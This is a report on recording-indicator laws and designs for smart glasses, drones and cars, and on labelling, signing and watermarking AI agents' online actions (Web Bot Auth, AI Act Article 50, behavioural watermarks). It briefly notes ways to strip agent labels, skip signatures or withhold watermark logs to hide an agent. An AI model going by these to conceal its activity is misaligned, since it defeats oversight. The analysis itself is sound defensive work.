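In Germany, whether a product is legal may depend on its indicator light. Section 8 of the telecommunications and digital services privacy law, the TDDDG, bans devices disguised as everyday objects if they are particularly suited to, and intended for, recording people unnoticed. In 2017 the Federal Network Agency applied an earlier version of the ban to Cayla, a talking doll that could transmit children's conversations. The agency and Hamburg's data protection commissioner disagree about whether the ban covers smart glasses that have such a light. In August 2026 the human rights organisation HateAid filed a criminal complaint in Frankfurt against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and eyewear retailers, arguing that merely selling the glasses is an offence, Eunews reports. Bitkom, a digital industry association, prefers public information and better product design to a ban.

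### Laws against disabling the light

In 2026, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1130, which would make it a crime to disable a recording light, but the governor vetoed it. On 30 September, the veto was awaiting consideration in the Senate (CalMatters, *SB 1130*, 2026).

In April, the bill dealt with the manufacture, sale, purchase and use of technology for disabling indicators, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Invasion of privacy* (2026). The final version also banned disabling an indicator, with a penalty of a fine of up to $1,500, imprisonment or both. It also banned using a wearable device to record people without their explicit consent in parts of a business where they could reasonably expect privacy. Exemptions covered hearing aids and other uses that people need because of a disability.

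From 2028, the bill would also have prohibited making or selling a wearable recorder unless its indicator was prominent enough to alert "a reasonable person in the vicinity". Installing a light would not have been enough if bystanders were unlikely to notice it. Anyone who knowingly broke this rule, or knowingly dealt in technology to defeat an indicator, would have faced a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The official summary mentions disabling an indicator but not covering one, so a court might have had to decide whether putting tape over a working light was a crime.

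Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, who wrote the bill, argued that many people don't know this technology exists. The California State Assembly listed Consumer Reports and the California Federation of Labor Unions among the supporters, and the state's chamber of commerce and restaurant association among the opponents. Other states have considered similar measures. LexisNexis' *Privacy Concerns About Smart Glasses Catch Legislators' Eyes* reports that Louisiana lawmakers introduced a bill on wearable devices, and Tech Newsday's *Pennsylvania bill would require smart glasses to display recording indicators* describes a proposal in Pennsylvania.

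### Drones that broadcast their position

US aviation law already requires drones to emit a signal, regulates their design and addresses tampering, as SB 1130 would have done for glasses. Under the Remote ID rule, Part 89 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a drone must continuously broadcast an identification number, its position, altitude and speed, and the location of the pilot's control station. The broadcast must be compatible with personal wireless devices, so a neighbour with a suitable phone app may be able to see where both the drone and its pilot are. The broadcast does not include the pilot's name, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can give it to the police.

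Part 89 requires manufacturers to design the drone so that it "reduces the ability of a person to tamper" with Remote ID. The rule doesn't require the drone to be tamper-proof or specify how much reduction is enough. A more concrete requirement is an interlock. The drone must test its Remote ID equipment before each flight and be unable to take off if the equipment isn't working. If the equipment fails in the air, the drone warns the pilot, who must land as soon as practicable.

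Owners of older drones can attach a separate broadcast module. The module must also test itself, but it doesn't have to be able to stop the drone from taking off, so this option relies more on the owner's honesty. Part 89 also doesn't require a digital signature on the broadcast, so someone who receives a message on their phone can't be sure it came from the drone it describes.

The rule does not require Remote ID on recreational drones of 250 grams or less, and manufacturers sell camera drones just below that weight. Pilots may also fly without it at sites the FAA has approved for this purpose. A person who sees a drone but finds no signal therefore cannot conclude that the pilot is breaking the law. Remote ID also doesn't show whether a drone is filming, since Part 89 covers identity and location, not cameras.

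Drone pilots had to comply with Remote ID from September 2023, but the FAA delayed enforcement until March 2024, partly because broadcast modules were hard to buy. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the police agencies it interviewed knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in investigations. This suggests that pilots who ignored the rule faced little risk from local police, but it doesn't show how many did so. A count of Remote ID signals doesn't show this either, because it misses every drone that isn't broadcasting, so researchers need a second way of detecting drones, such as radar, to estimate the compliance rate.

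Remote ID also reduces the pilot's privacy. A drone-racing company and its owner challenged the rule as warrantless surveillance, and a federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2022. The court's reasoning may not carry over to glasses. A drone flight is short and takes place in regulated airspace, whereas people may wear glasses all day. If the glasses broadcast a fixed identification number, anyone with a receiver could follow the wearer around a city. According to the G7 compendium, EU regulators recommended random identifiers for connected devices to prevent this kind of tracking.

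### Lamps on self-driving cars

A turquoise lamp on a car is meant to show other road users that the car is driving itself. Mercedes-Benz developed such lamps for Drive Pilot, a system that takes over in certain motorway traffic and lets the driver look away from the road. The lamps are built into the headlights, tail lights and wing mirrors. They help the police, who could not otherwise tell whether a driver watching a film was allowed to do so.

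In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz announced that it had permission to use the lamps in California and Nevada. California's permit covered only test vehicles and initially lasted two years, so the company would have needed a renewal to keep using the lamps there throughout 2026. Nevada's covers production cars from the 2026 model year. Both permits apply only to Mercedes-Benz, and the US federal standard for vehicle lighting doesn't require the lamps.

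A pedestrian therefore can't assume that a car without a turquoise lamp has a human driver, since a driverless taxi from another company may not have one. Tampering is also likely to differ from that with smart glasses, where a wearer has a reason to remove the light to film secretly. A driver who wants to use a phone has a reason to fake a turquoise lamp, so the lamp would mainly need protection against forgery.

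The lamp gives no information about the car's cameras. Since September 2023, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has regulated the use of mobile cameras to film people in public places for business purposes, as Yulchon's *PIPC Publishes New Guideline* (2024) explains. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Enforcement Decree of the Personal Information Protection Act* lists the covered devices, including eyeglasses, watches, phones, vehicles and drones.

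Anyone who films must make this easy for people to recognise, using a light, sound, sign, written notice, announcement or similar means. A 2024 guide, according to Asia Business Daily's *To Use Videos Filmed by Autonomous Vehicles and Robots for AI*, asks operators of self-driving cars to show on the front and both sides of the car that it is filming and for whom, so a pedestrian can learn more from the notice than from a light.

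According to Prighter's *Indication of Photographing with Mobile Visual Data Processing Devices*, the operator may use a government website when a notice on the spot is difficult, as with aerial filming. People in a park would have to know about the website and think to check it. Remote ID gives them a live signal, but no information about filming. The Korean duty covers only business filming, so someone who wears camera glasses for private amusement does not have to signal under it.

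### Whether existing laws are enough

In the US, opponents of new device rules argue that governments should punish misuse instead. Ambrose (2026) makes this case in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. All 50 states have laws on recording conversations. New York's courts bar smart glasses from courtrooms, where they had already banned filming with phones. Ambrose adds that phones and early cameras provoked similar fears, and that someone who wants to film strangers could stream from a phone all day with no warning light.

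Ambrose does support action against accessories that block the recording light without triggering the glasses' safeguards. The models are the federal ban on signal jammers and state bans on licence plate covers designed to defeat toll cameras. These bans target tampering tools, much like the April version of SB 1130, so a similar ban for glasses would probably require new legislation. The sharper disagreement is over whether the law should also dictate the design of the glasses and punish wearers who disable the light.

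The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Out, damned spot! Precautionary regulation could threaten the future of wearable AI* objects to punishing people who disable a light but do nothing else wrong. A parent who switches it off to avoid waking a baby has harmed nobody. But strangers cannot tell that parent's glasses from those of somebody who disabled the light to film them. A ban that applied only where other people are present would meet much of this objection.

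The two sides also disagree about several facts, including whether filming with glasses is as easy to notice as filming with a phone. Ambrose is right that a phone can film secretly, for example from a shirt pocket, but the EDPB and Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch consider filming with glasses harder to notice. If they are right, the comparison with phones understates how often people will miss the camera.

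Another question is whether victims learn enough to use the laws that already exist. At a Boston spray pool in August 2026, witnesses told police that a man was filming children with a phone and a pair of camera sunglasses. Police seized both, and he has pleaded not guilty to the resulting charges, according to SmarterArticles. The police could act because other people noticed. Even when somebody notices, laws on recording conversations may not cover silent video, since they generally protect speech.

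Commentators also disagree about whether manufacturers will maintain good signals without a rule. The Competitive Enterprise Institute argues that public unease about covert filming gives manufacturers enough reason to do so. UC Today's *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe* reports that engagement by regulators contributed to a larger, blinking light and to tamper detection on Meta's glasses. This is evidence that general privacy law can improve a device without a special rule for glasses. But European regulators could rely on the GDPR, and the US still lacks the comprehensive federal privacy law that Ambrose also recommends.

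## Designs for devices that must announce themselves

The EDPB wants the indicators on smart glasses to be difficult or impossible to disable, and US rules call for drones that are hard to tamper with, but neither specifies how to build such a device. Engineers have developed several designs for laptops, phones and household sensors. Each guarantees that the sensor cannot run without its signal if certain assumptions hold, for example that nobody opens the case.

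A guarantee that the light is on whenever the camera is active would reassure bystanders when they see the light off. False alarms matter less, because a light that sometimes comes on while the camera is idle does not conceal any recording, although people may learn to ignore it.

### Lights switched by software and lights wired to the camera

In the cheapest design, software controls the light, so the manufacturer only has to add the light and a few lines of code. A program starts the camera with one command and turns on the light with another, so whoever controls the software can start the camera without turning on the light. That could be the manufacturer, an owner who has modified the device, or an attacker who has infected it with malware. The manufacturer can improve the signal later with an update, but an update can also weaken it.

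The dot that Apple added to iPhone screens in September 2020 originally had the same weakness. It appears when an app has access to the camera or microphone. Steffin and Classen (2025), in *Modern iOS Security Features*, concluded that an ordinary system program was responsible for the dot, and they hid it on an iPhone 8 whose software they already controlled. They considered the early dot useful against apps that request the camera in the normal way, but not against an attacker who has compromised the phone.

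An interlock uses a physical connection, rather than a second command, to turn on the light. The simplest kind connects the light to the camera's power supply so that the camera can't receive power unless the light does too. Apple's *Don't close your MacBook, MacBook Air, or MacBook Pro with a cover* states that a Mac laptop's camera can't activate without its green light. If the wiring is right, even the most privileged software can't turn on the camera without the light. This stops remote attackers from hiding that the camera is on, but not someone who can open the case or cover the light.

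A camera's indicator light has to be wired to something the camera cannot work without, such as its power, and not to a status signal that software can influence, which researchers showed was possible on older MacBooks in 2014. The designer also has to decide what happens when the light burns out. If the light and the camera are wired in parallel to the same supply, the camera keeps working. If the camera's current has to pass through the light, the camera stops working, which is safer for bystanders but more annoying for the owner.

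Wiring can guarantee that the light has power, but not that it is visible from outside. For that, the device also needs a check that prevents the camera from starting if something blocks the light. Meta says its glasses have such a check, and drones do something similar when they test their Remote ID equipment before take-off. But software usually makes the decision, which brings back some of the vulnerability to attack that the wiring had removed.

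A wired light needs its own component and a place in the casing, and the manufacturer can't fix a wiring mistake with a software update. A photograph also takes only a fraction of a second, so a light that simply follows the camera's power could go out before anybody looks up, unless the designer adds a circuit to keep it on longer.

### A dot drawn by an isolated part of the chip

The MacBook Neo, a 2026 laptop, shows a green dot on the screen instead of using a separate camera light. According to Apple's security guide, the laptop's architecture is designed to stop untrusted software from using the camera without showing the dot, even if that software has taken over the kernel, the core of the operating system.

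Apple's guide does not explain how the MacBook Neo protects its on-screen camera dot from malware, but the developer Guilherme Rambo gave an account in Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026). The code for the dot runs in an exclave, a part of the system with its own small operating system that the kernel can reach only through a narrow interface, much like a trusted execution environment. The exclave draws the dot directly on the screen hardware, so malware in the kernel can't paint over it. Rambo calls the result "almost as secure" as a hardware light. Unlike the light on other Macs, the dot also shows when the microphone is in use.

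Steffin and Classen reached a similar but more tentative conclusion about newer iPhones. They infer that the decision to show the dot and the message to the display chip both stay inside the isolated area, which would make the dot much harder to suppress. They could not confirm this because Apple has withheld the relevant code. People who rely on the isolated dot therefore have to trust Apple's code and hope that nobody finds a flaw in it, whereas an engineer with the circuit diagram can check a wired light.

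The guarantee also depends on the age of the device. The M4 iPad Pro was the first with the isolated indicator, according to iMore's *This secret M4 iPad security feature keeps your camera and microphone more*, and older devices lack the necessary chip. The green dot can look the same on an old iPhone and a new one, even though the protection behind it is very different.

A more basic limitation for bystanders is that when somebody films them with a phone's rear camera, the dot faces the person filming. The isolation protects owners from malware on their own devices, but it doesn't help bystanders, and it would be hard to transfer to glasses, which have no outward-facing screen.

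### Physical shutters

A shutter blocks the camera's view even if the software misreports whether the camera is on. A remote attacker cannot slide a manual shutter open, and anyone in front of the device can see that it is closed. However, anyone who can touch the device can open the shutter, and the more common problem is that people forget to close it. Do, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* that most people who cover their webcams by hand sometimes forget to put the cover back. A shutter also leaves the microphone working.

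Apple warns that closing a MacBook with a cover over the camera might damage the display, and that the cover can block the sensor that adjusts the screen's brightness. It advises people who must use a cover to choose one no thicker than 0.1 mm, about the thickness of printer paper, and suggests that everyone else rely on the camera's green light. A closed cover prevents the camera from seeing anything, while the light only shows that the camera has already started.

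On camera glasses, the wearer would decide when to open the shutter, so it would not protect bystanders from a wearer who wants to film, except that an open shutter might make people suspicious.

### PAISA, step by step

Lights and shutters work only for people who can see them, and a guest in a rented flat may not spot a camera on a high shelf. PAISA, the research design in which devices announce themselves to nearby phones, uses radio instead. At the factory, the device's secure region generates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one. The manufacturer stores a hash of the genuine software in the same region. This hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.

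The manufacturer also publishes a signed description of the device on its server, including the device's sensors, purpose, location and public key. The description covers actuators too, which are parts that act on their surroundings, such as locks and alarms. Jakkamsetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel guest with epilepsy, who would want to know that the smoke alarm sets off a strobe light.

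Each time the device starts up, it exchanges signed messages with the manufacturer's server to get the time. The protection against replayed announcements depends on a reliable clock, which cheap devices rarely have.

During normal use, a timer that only the secure region controls interrupts the device at fixed intervals, and no other task can take priority over this interrupt. The secure region hashes the ordinary software and compares the result with the stored hash. It then builds an announcement containing the time, a link to the description, the result of the comparison, a random number and a signature over all of these. The announcement is about 116 bytes and fits in a spare field of a Wi-Fi beacon, the short message a router sends to advertise its network, so a phone can receive it without joining any network.

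Malware could otherwise keep the radio too busy to send announcements, so ordinary software has to send its traffic through the secure region, which gives announcements priority. If malware tries to take over the timer or the radio directly, the chip detects the violation and the device restarts, then announces itself before doing anything else.

The guest's app checks that the time in the announcement is recent and downloads the description. It verifies the manufacturer's signature on the description, then verifies the announcement with the device's public key from the description. If everything matches, the guest sees what the device is and what it can do. If the software comparison failed, the app warns that someone may have compromised the device.

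The download itself creates a privacy risk. Every phone that looks up a device sends a request to the manufacturer's server, so the manufacturer could tell that the same guest visited several places. Jakkamsetti and colleagues suggest anonymous retrieval through a network such as Tor, but acknowledge that this may be impractical or, in some countries, illegal.

### What PAISA guarantees and what it costs

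Malware in the camera's ordinary software cannot stop, forge or replay the announcements as long as the chip's isolation works, the manufacturer is honest and the guest's phone is free of malware. This guarantee does not cover physical attacks, radio jamming or devices that never joined the scheme.

PAISA's attestation compares the stored program with the original, so it detects malware that changes the program but misses attacks that hijack the program while it is running and leave the stored copy untouched. The result may also be out of date. Jakkamsetti and colleagues describe a device that announces itself every ten seconds but checks its software only once a day, so a guest would learn only that the software was intact at some point in the past 24 hours.

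A valid announcement lists what the device can sense but doesn't show whether its camera is recording. Remote ID similarly identifies a drone without revealing whether it is filming. A list of capabilities is enough for a guest deciding whether to stay in a room, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a particular conversation is being recorded.

Jakkamsetti and colleagues built a prototype using a Google Pixel 6 phone and a development board that measured temperature, rather than a camera. An announcement took an average of 236 milliseconds, including about 230 for the signature. Checking 64 kilobytes of software took about one millisecond. The phone took about 1.07 seconds to receive and verify an announcement, though it can process several at once.

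Frequent announcements alert passers-by sooner but leave the device less time for its normal work. If an announcement takes about 0.25 seconds and the device works normally for *T* seconds between announcements, the share of processor time left for normal work is *T*/(*T* + 0.25). With *T* = 1 this is 80%, which Jakkamsetti and colleagues consider too low for most uses. With *T* = 100 it is 99.7%, but a person walking at a normal pace covers about 140 metres in that time and could pass the camera before it announces itself. Ten seconds, which leaves about 97.6%, looks like a reasonable compromise.

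A device with a predictable schedule, such as a smart speaker, could instead sign its announcements in advance, perhaps a whole day's worth at midnight. This would remove most of the delay, but the announcements could not reveal malware that infected the device after they were signed.

The design also requires a lot of trusted code, 184 kilobytes on the main board and 682 on the Wi-Fi board, and a flaw in any of it could undermine the guarantee. Jakkamsetti and colleagues recommend stripping the Wi-Fi software down to what the announcements need, but they had to keep the rest so that the device's ordinary programs could share the radio. A second radio would cost more and use more energy.

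### Announcing only on request

PAISA's devices keep transmitting even when nobody new is nearby. In *DB-PAISA* (Bagayatkar, Kim and Tsudik, 2025), the phone instead sends a request over Bluetooth, and nearby devices reply by reporting their presence and capabilities. The secure region still handles the response, so malware in the ordinary software can't block it. Bagayatkar and colleagues built a working prototype that other researchers can obtain and run.

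Responding on request saves processor time and radio traffic when there are no visitors, but the device has to keep listening. Jakkamsetti and colleagues had already identified this as a difficulty for devices that sleep to save power. The bystander's phone also has to send the first message. An app could do this automatically, but a person without the app would learn nothing, as with the original PAISA.

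Both schemes could mislead people who do have the app. If only some manufacturers take part, a guest whose phone lists a thermostat and a doorbell may assume the list is complete, even though the room also has a hidden camera. Bagayatkar and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme might create this false sense of privacy. Unless nearly all devices take part, people become more likely to make this mistake as the app becomes more familiar.

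### Letting people see that a sensor is cut off

With PAISA, people have to trust a chain of keys and signatures that few of them understand. Do and colleagues propose an alternative they call physically-intuitive privacy and security. They observe that many people unplug smart speakers instead of pressing the mute button, because an unplugged speaker obviously can't listen, whereas they can't tell what the button does. People distrust even the mute buttons that do prevent the microphone from capturing sound.

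The proposal has three principles. People should control the sensor through a physical action they understand, such as covering it. They should be able to perceive whether it is on, and physics should guarantee that what they perceive is true. The sensor should switch off by itself when the person has finished using it, so nobody has to remember to do it.

Smart Webcam Cover puts a film over a laptop's camera. The film is opaque by default and becomes transparent only when current flows through it. A person presses a button to use the camera. When a separate light detector senses that the laptop's camera light has gone out, the film turns opaque again. The detector has no connection to the laptop, so malware can't interfere with it. If malware switched off the camera light, the film would turn opaque.

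Candid Mic is a wireless microphone powered by light-sensitive cells, in a case that opens like a clamshell. The wire from the cells to the electronics crosses the hinge in plain view, and closing the case visibly breaks the connection. A small display is magenta without power and turns clear when it receives 0.45 volts, revealing green paper underneath. Candid Mic only partly follows the third principle, because it doesn't close by itself if the owner walks away.

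The third prototype, On-demand RFID, is a tag like those in door passes and contactless cards. Its antenna has a gap, so nobody can read the tag until its owner presses on it. Pressing makes a red conductive liquid flow into the gap and complete the antenna. Trapped air pushes the liquid back when the owner lets go.

The team tested each prototype in an experiment where every participant compared it with existing products. Twenty people who already used webcam covers trusted Smart Webcam Cover more than manual ones, partly because they didn't have to remember to close it. Sixteen people who worried about secret recording trusted Candid Mic more than an ordinary smart speaker. Seventeen people trusted the new RFID tag more than ordinary tags with or without a protective wallet.

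In these experiments, trust meant the participants' belief that the sensor would not work against their wishes, whether or not it was actually secure. Do and colleagues note that a dishonest maker could build a microphone like Candid Mic with a hidden energy store, so that it stayed on after the visible connection broke. People might then trust it more than a mute button that really works. A visible break in a wire is good evidence that the microphone is off only if it has no other source of power, and a user can't see whether it does.

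All three prototypes are for people's own devices. Do and colleagues regard protecting bystanders as an unsolved problem, because aligning a sensor with its user's intentions doesn't help someone the user intends to film. They mention a few earlier designs that come closer to solving it. Ahmad and colleagues proposed a smart speaker that visibly disconnects its microphone cable when muted, so that visitors can also check that it is muted. Steil and colleagues built a head-mounted camera with a shutter that closes in sensitive situations.

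*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes BystandARIA, a system in which the bystander sends the signal instead. The bystander carries a flashing LED, and software that processes the glasses' video recognises the flashes and turns blurring of that person's face on or off. In controlled tests it detected the LED signals with 85% accuracy, but lighting, distance and movement affected the results. The system works only if the bystander carries the LED and the wearer runs software that respects the request.

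### Whether makers build it and people look

A proof that PAISA's announcements always go out doesn't help a guest if no camera on the market sends them. According to Jakkamsetti and colleagues, manufacturers have little incentive to adopt security features from research. Apple did put an isolated indicator into its products, but that feature protects Apple's own customers. PAISA mainly protects people other than the buyer, so a manufacturer would pay for it while much of the benefit might go to a competitor's customers. Drones broadcast Remote ID because the law requires it, and household cameras may need a similar rule.

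These designs also cannot guarantee that anyone notices the signal. A wired light guarantees only that current flows, and PAISA guarantees only that a radio message leaves the device. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of camera glasses, points out that LEDs fail to alert people who are distracted, face the other way or have a sensory impairment. A more secure circuit would not fix these failures, because none of them involves tampering.

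Researchers have to test bystanders to find out how often they miss a recording signal. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, recommends measuring whether people recognise that a device is recording. Studies of wearers can't replace these tests, as *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* notes about a two-week diary study that collected wearers' accounts of the people around them. Wearers can report that nobody objected, but they can't report how many people failed to see the recording light.

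## Designs for signing and watermarking what agents do online

When an AI agent fills in a dental practice's online booking form, the practice receives only data, which can be identical to what a patient's own browser would send. A signal that discloses the agent has to be sent with the request or be built into the agent's pattern of behaviour. Engineers have tried digital signatures for requests and watermarks for behaviour, and the signatures are closer to everyday use.

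### Agent identifiers

The agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed could be designed in several ways. An identifier could show only that an agent is involved, or it could point to a particular agent. It could go on everything the agent does or only on significant actions, such as purchases. Its form depends on the output, so a picture might carry a watermark and a web request a header, which is a line of information sent with the request. The designer also decides who can see the identifier. For a payment, that could be the bank, the recipient, or both.

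An identifier showing that an AI agent made a booking lets a dental practice treat the booking with more care. If the identifier is unique to that agent, the practice can also complain about the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest linking the identifier to an "agent card", which could list the agent's goals and permissions, safety test results for the underlying model, and the people and companies responsible. If someone reported an agent for running a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier in the transactions to the card, then ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

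The deployer is well placed to attach identifiers because everything the agent does already passes through the deployer's systems. This doesn't work when people download a model and run an agent on their own computer. Chan and colleagues consider asking cloud companies to watch for large deployments, which use enough computing power to be noticeable, but this would miss a single agent on a home computer.

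### The argument that EU law already required labels

Chan (2025), in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, argued that an agent's web requests and browser actions, such as mouse clicks, are probably among the "outputs" that providers must mark under Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act. The Act's definition of an AI system gives "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments" as an example of an output, and buying something online fits that description. The list of examples is also open-ended, and many actions take the form of text, which Article 50(2) names.

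Chan admits that this reading of "output" would also cover things nobody needs to label, such as the probabilities a model computes before choosing its next word. Chan therefore also relies on the article's purpose of reducing deception and manipulation. When agents like or share a political post, people may mistake the activity for human opinion. If the agents' requests carried labels, the platform could count those likes and shares separately. If the labels also named the provider and included a pseudonym for the user, the platform could report a misbehaving agent to its provider without learning who the user was.

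Chan also argues that others must be able to verify who made a label and whether anyone has altered it. Otherwise, somebody could discredit a real person's message by marking it as AI-made. A digital signature over the label would prevent this.

Chan acknowledges that the proposal has limits. Anyone who can edit a request before it goes out can remove the label without changing the action. A platform may receive the label and never show it to its users. Even people who see it may ignore it, or distrust accurate information because an AI produced it. And if most online activity comes to involve AI, a label that shows only that AI was involved will carry little information. A label that showed whose agent it is would be more useful, but Article 50(2) doesn't require that.

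Chan suggests that recipients can respond to the removal of labels by refusing unlabelled requests. Web browsers began to treat encrypted connections as the norm in a similar way, after Let's Encrypt, a free service, made the necessary certificates easy for websites to get. Refusing requests works only once labels are so common that a recipient can reasonably turn away everyone without one.

Contrary to Chan's reading, the European Commission's final guidelines exempt web requests and browser actions on the ground that people are not meant to perceive them directly. That reasoning fits a request for weather data better than it fits a like, since people see the number of likes go up. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, describes the exempt machine-to-machine outputs as those processed "without any exposure to humans". Someone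 could argue that a like falls outside that description, but they would also have to show that a like is AI-generated content.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Operators can sign their agents' requests without any legal duty to do so. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a common method called Web Bot Auth. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the group's current draft, which may still change. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which protects websites and delivers their pages, and Major works for Google.

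The existing ways for automated programs to identify themselves are weak. A program can name itself in the User-Agent header, but any other program can copy the name. An operator can publish the internet addresses its agents use, but cloud companies rent out addresses, so it may be unclear who is using one. An agent could also share a password with each website, but this is impractical if the agent might visit any site.

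With Web Bot Auth, the operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address it controls. The agent signs chosen parts of each request with the secret key and adds three headers, which contain the signature, a list of the parts it covers, and the web address of the public key. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key to avoid fetching it for every request.

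How much protection this gives depends on what the agent signs. At a minimum, the signature can cover the website's name, the key's address, and the times when the signature was made and expires. Anyone who obtained such a signature could reuse it for any page or action on the same website until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. They also advise agents that want tighter protection to sign the specific page and the type of request, such as fetching a page or submitting a form.

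To protect the contents of a submitted form, the agent must also compute a fingerprint of them and sign it. The draft makes this step optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. A dental practice, however, cares mostly about the contents of the form. Without the signed fingerprint, the practice could not tell from the signature whether somebody had changed the appointment date in transit.

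The draft has no quick way to cancel a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from its page, but websites that have stored a copy will keep accepting it until they refresh that copy.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever signed the covered parts of the request holds the secret key matching the public key at the published address. The website can then recognise the same signer when it returns and, if the address belongs to a well-known company's domain, connect the request to that domain. As Meunier and Major point out, the signature doesn't prove who operates the agent, that the agent is harmless, or that anyone authorised the request. The protocol is for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. A scammer could register a domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly, then set up another address if websites blocked the first.

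A signature doesn't prove that AI is involved. The draft covers automated programs in general, so a script that checks whether a website is online could sign its requests the same way. An agent may add a signed statement of its purpose, but the signature proves only that the agent made the statement.

The draft also leaves out delegation, meaning proof that one party may act for another. In one of its examples, a user's agent visits a website through a browser run by another company, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. The website can verify that the browser forwarded a request signed by the agent, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. For the dental practice, a correctly signed booking therefore doesn't prove that a patient asked for it.

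The signature identifies an agent to the website but not to the website's users. The check runs on the website's server, or at a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, and the draft doesn't require either to pass on the result. The receptionist who sees a new booking may not know that an agent made it, even if the practice's software has detected this. In Chan's example of a video call with an agent that has a human-looking avatar, the platform would verify the agent's label and show the result to the person on the call. A forum could similarly put a badge on posts that arrived in signed requests.

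Web Bot Auth protects well against forgery and alteration, because forging a signature requires the secret key and changing a signed part of the request makes the check fail. But it doesn't protect against removal, since an operator can choose not to sign, and an unsigned request still works unless the website requires a signature.

### What a missing signature means

When agents sign few of their requests, a missing signature is almost no evidence that a request came from a person. Suppose, hypothetically, that a website receives 1,000 requests, 300 from agents and 700 from people, and that people never sign. Without looking at signatures, the website would put the chance that a request came from an agent at 30%. If agents sign 60% of their requests, 820 requests are unsigned, and 120 of those (15%) come from agents. If agents sign only 10%, 970 requests are unsigned, and 270 of those (28%)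 come from agents, which is close to the original 30%.

If agents send a share *a* of all requests and sign a share *s* of their own, they account for *a*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *as*) of the unsigned requests. When *a* is 30%, agents would have to sign about 88% of their requests to bring their share of the unsigned ones below 5%.

A website that blocked every unsigned request would turn away 700 people, however many agents signed their requests. It would stop 270 agents if few of them signed and 120 if most did. As more agents sign, a missing signature therefore becomes better evidence that a visitor is human, and blocking unsigned requests becomes a worse way to stop agents.

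The calculation also treats all agents alike, but operators with more to hide have less reason to sign, so the 120 unsigned requests may include most of the ones the website would want to stop. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature does not show that a sender is automated, human or evading anything, and that the protocol gives websites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently.

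### Why short requests are hard to watermark

An operator can easily leave out a signature, but it is hard to watermark the request itself instead. A text watermark depends on choosing between equally good words, and a web request offers few such choices. For example, a booking form may accept a date in only one format, and Chan notes that a watermark that changed the format would make the request invalid.

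Watermarks are also hard to detect in short text, because unmarked text can match the pattern by chance. Suppose a secret key marks half of the options at each choice as favoured, and a watermarked generator picks a favoured option 75% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 choices, it will pick about 75 favoured options, and an unmarked generator would reach 75 less than once in a million attempts. Over four choices, it will pick about three, and an unmarked generator would pick three or more 31% of the time.

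Most web requests would also fall below the 200-token threshold in the EU's Code of Practice, even if the marking duty applied to them. According to a table in the law firm Orrick's guide *EU AI Act* (2026), the Code's robustness measure does not apply to systems that need only one layer of marking, so the watermark on longer plain text faces weaker requirements even though it has no metadata label as a backup.

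Watermarks are also harder to verify than signed labels because they can hide too little information to include a digital signature. Chan suggests exploring watermarks that point to verification information on an external website, but the request would still need enough room for the pointer.

### Watermarking an agent's choices

Researchers have tried to put a watermark in an agent's decisions instead of its words. An agent planning a trip might check flights or the user's calendar first, and either order may work. *Agent Guide* (2025) describes an early method that raises the probability of certain behaviours. A detector then checks whether the agent chose them more often than it otherwise would. Changing the probabilities could push the agent towards a worse choice, and in a long task one poor decision can lead to others.

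*AgentMark* (2026) tries to avoid this by leaving the probabilities unchanged. The model lists its possible next steps with a probability for each, and the watermark affects only how the system draws one from the list. In a simplified example, an agent is equally likely to start with flights or with the calendar. Without a watermark, the system would choose between them at random. With one, it uses a secret key to make the choice, which still looks random to everyone else, but someone with the key can work out what it should have been.

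After 20 such decisions, an unmarked agent would match the expected results about once in a million times. But if the agent has a 99% preference for one option at every step, an unmarked agent would match all 20 about 67% of the time, so a match is very weak evidence of a watermark. An agent that has only one sensible way to do a task can't carry a watermark in its choices, and short text presents the same difficulty.

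*Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a detector may see only an agent's actions, not the words or reasoning behind them. It also describes methods that aren't meant to inform bystanders, such as AgentWM, which makes an agent favour some of several equivalent ways of using its tools in order to protect a company's specially trained agent as its property. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026) aims for marks that survive paraphrasing and resist forgery, which would matter to anyone using a watermark as evidence against an agent's owner.

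The design in *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) depends heavily on the owner's cooperation. At each step, the system must list every action available to the agent, which is feasible on a web page with a fixed set of links and buttons. When the agent must write free text, such as a search query, it writes a single version without using the key, so that step carries no watermark. The owner also logs the probability of each action so a verifier can check the watermark later without running the model.

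The dental practice would therefore need the owner's logs as well as its own record of what the agent did. An owner who wanted to hide an agent could leave out the watermark or refuse to hand over the logs. The method could help an honest owner show, after a dispute, which actions its agent took, but it wouldn't alert the receptionist during the booking.

### A limit on all strong watermarks

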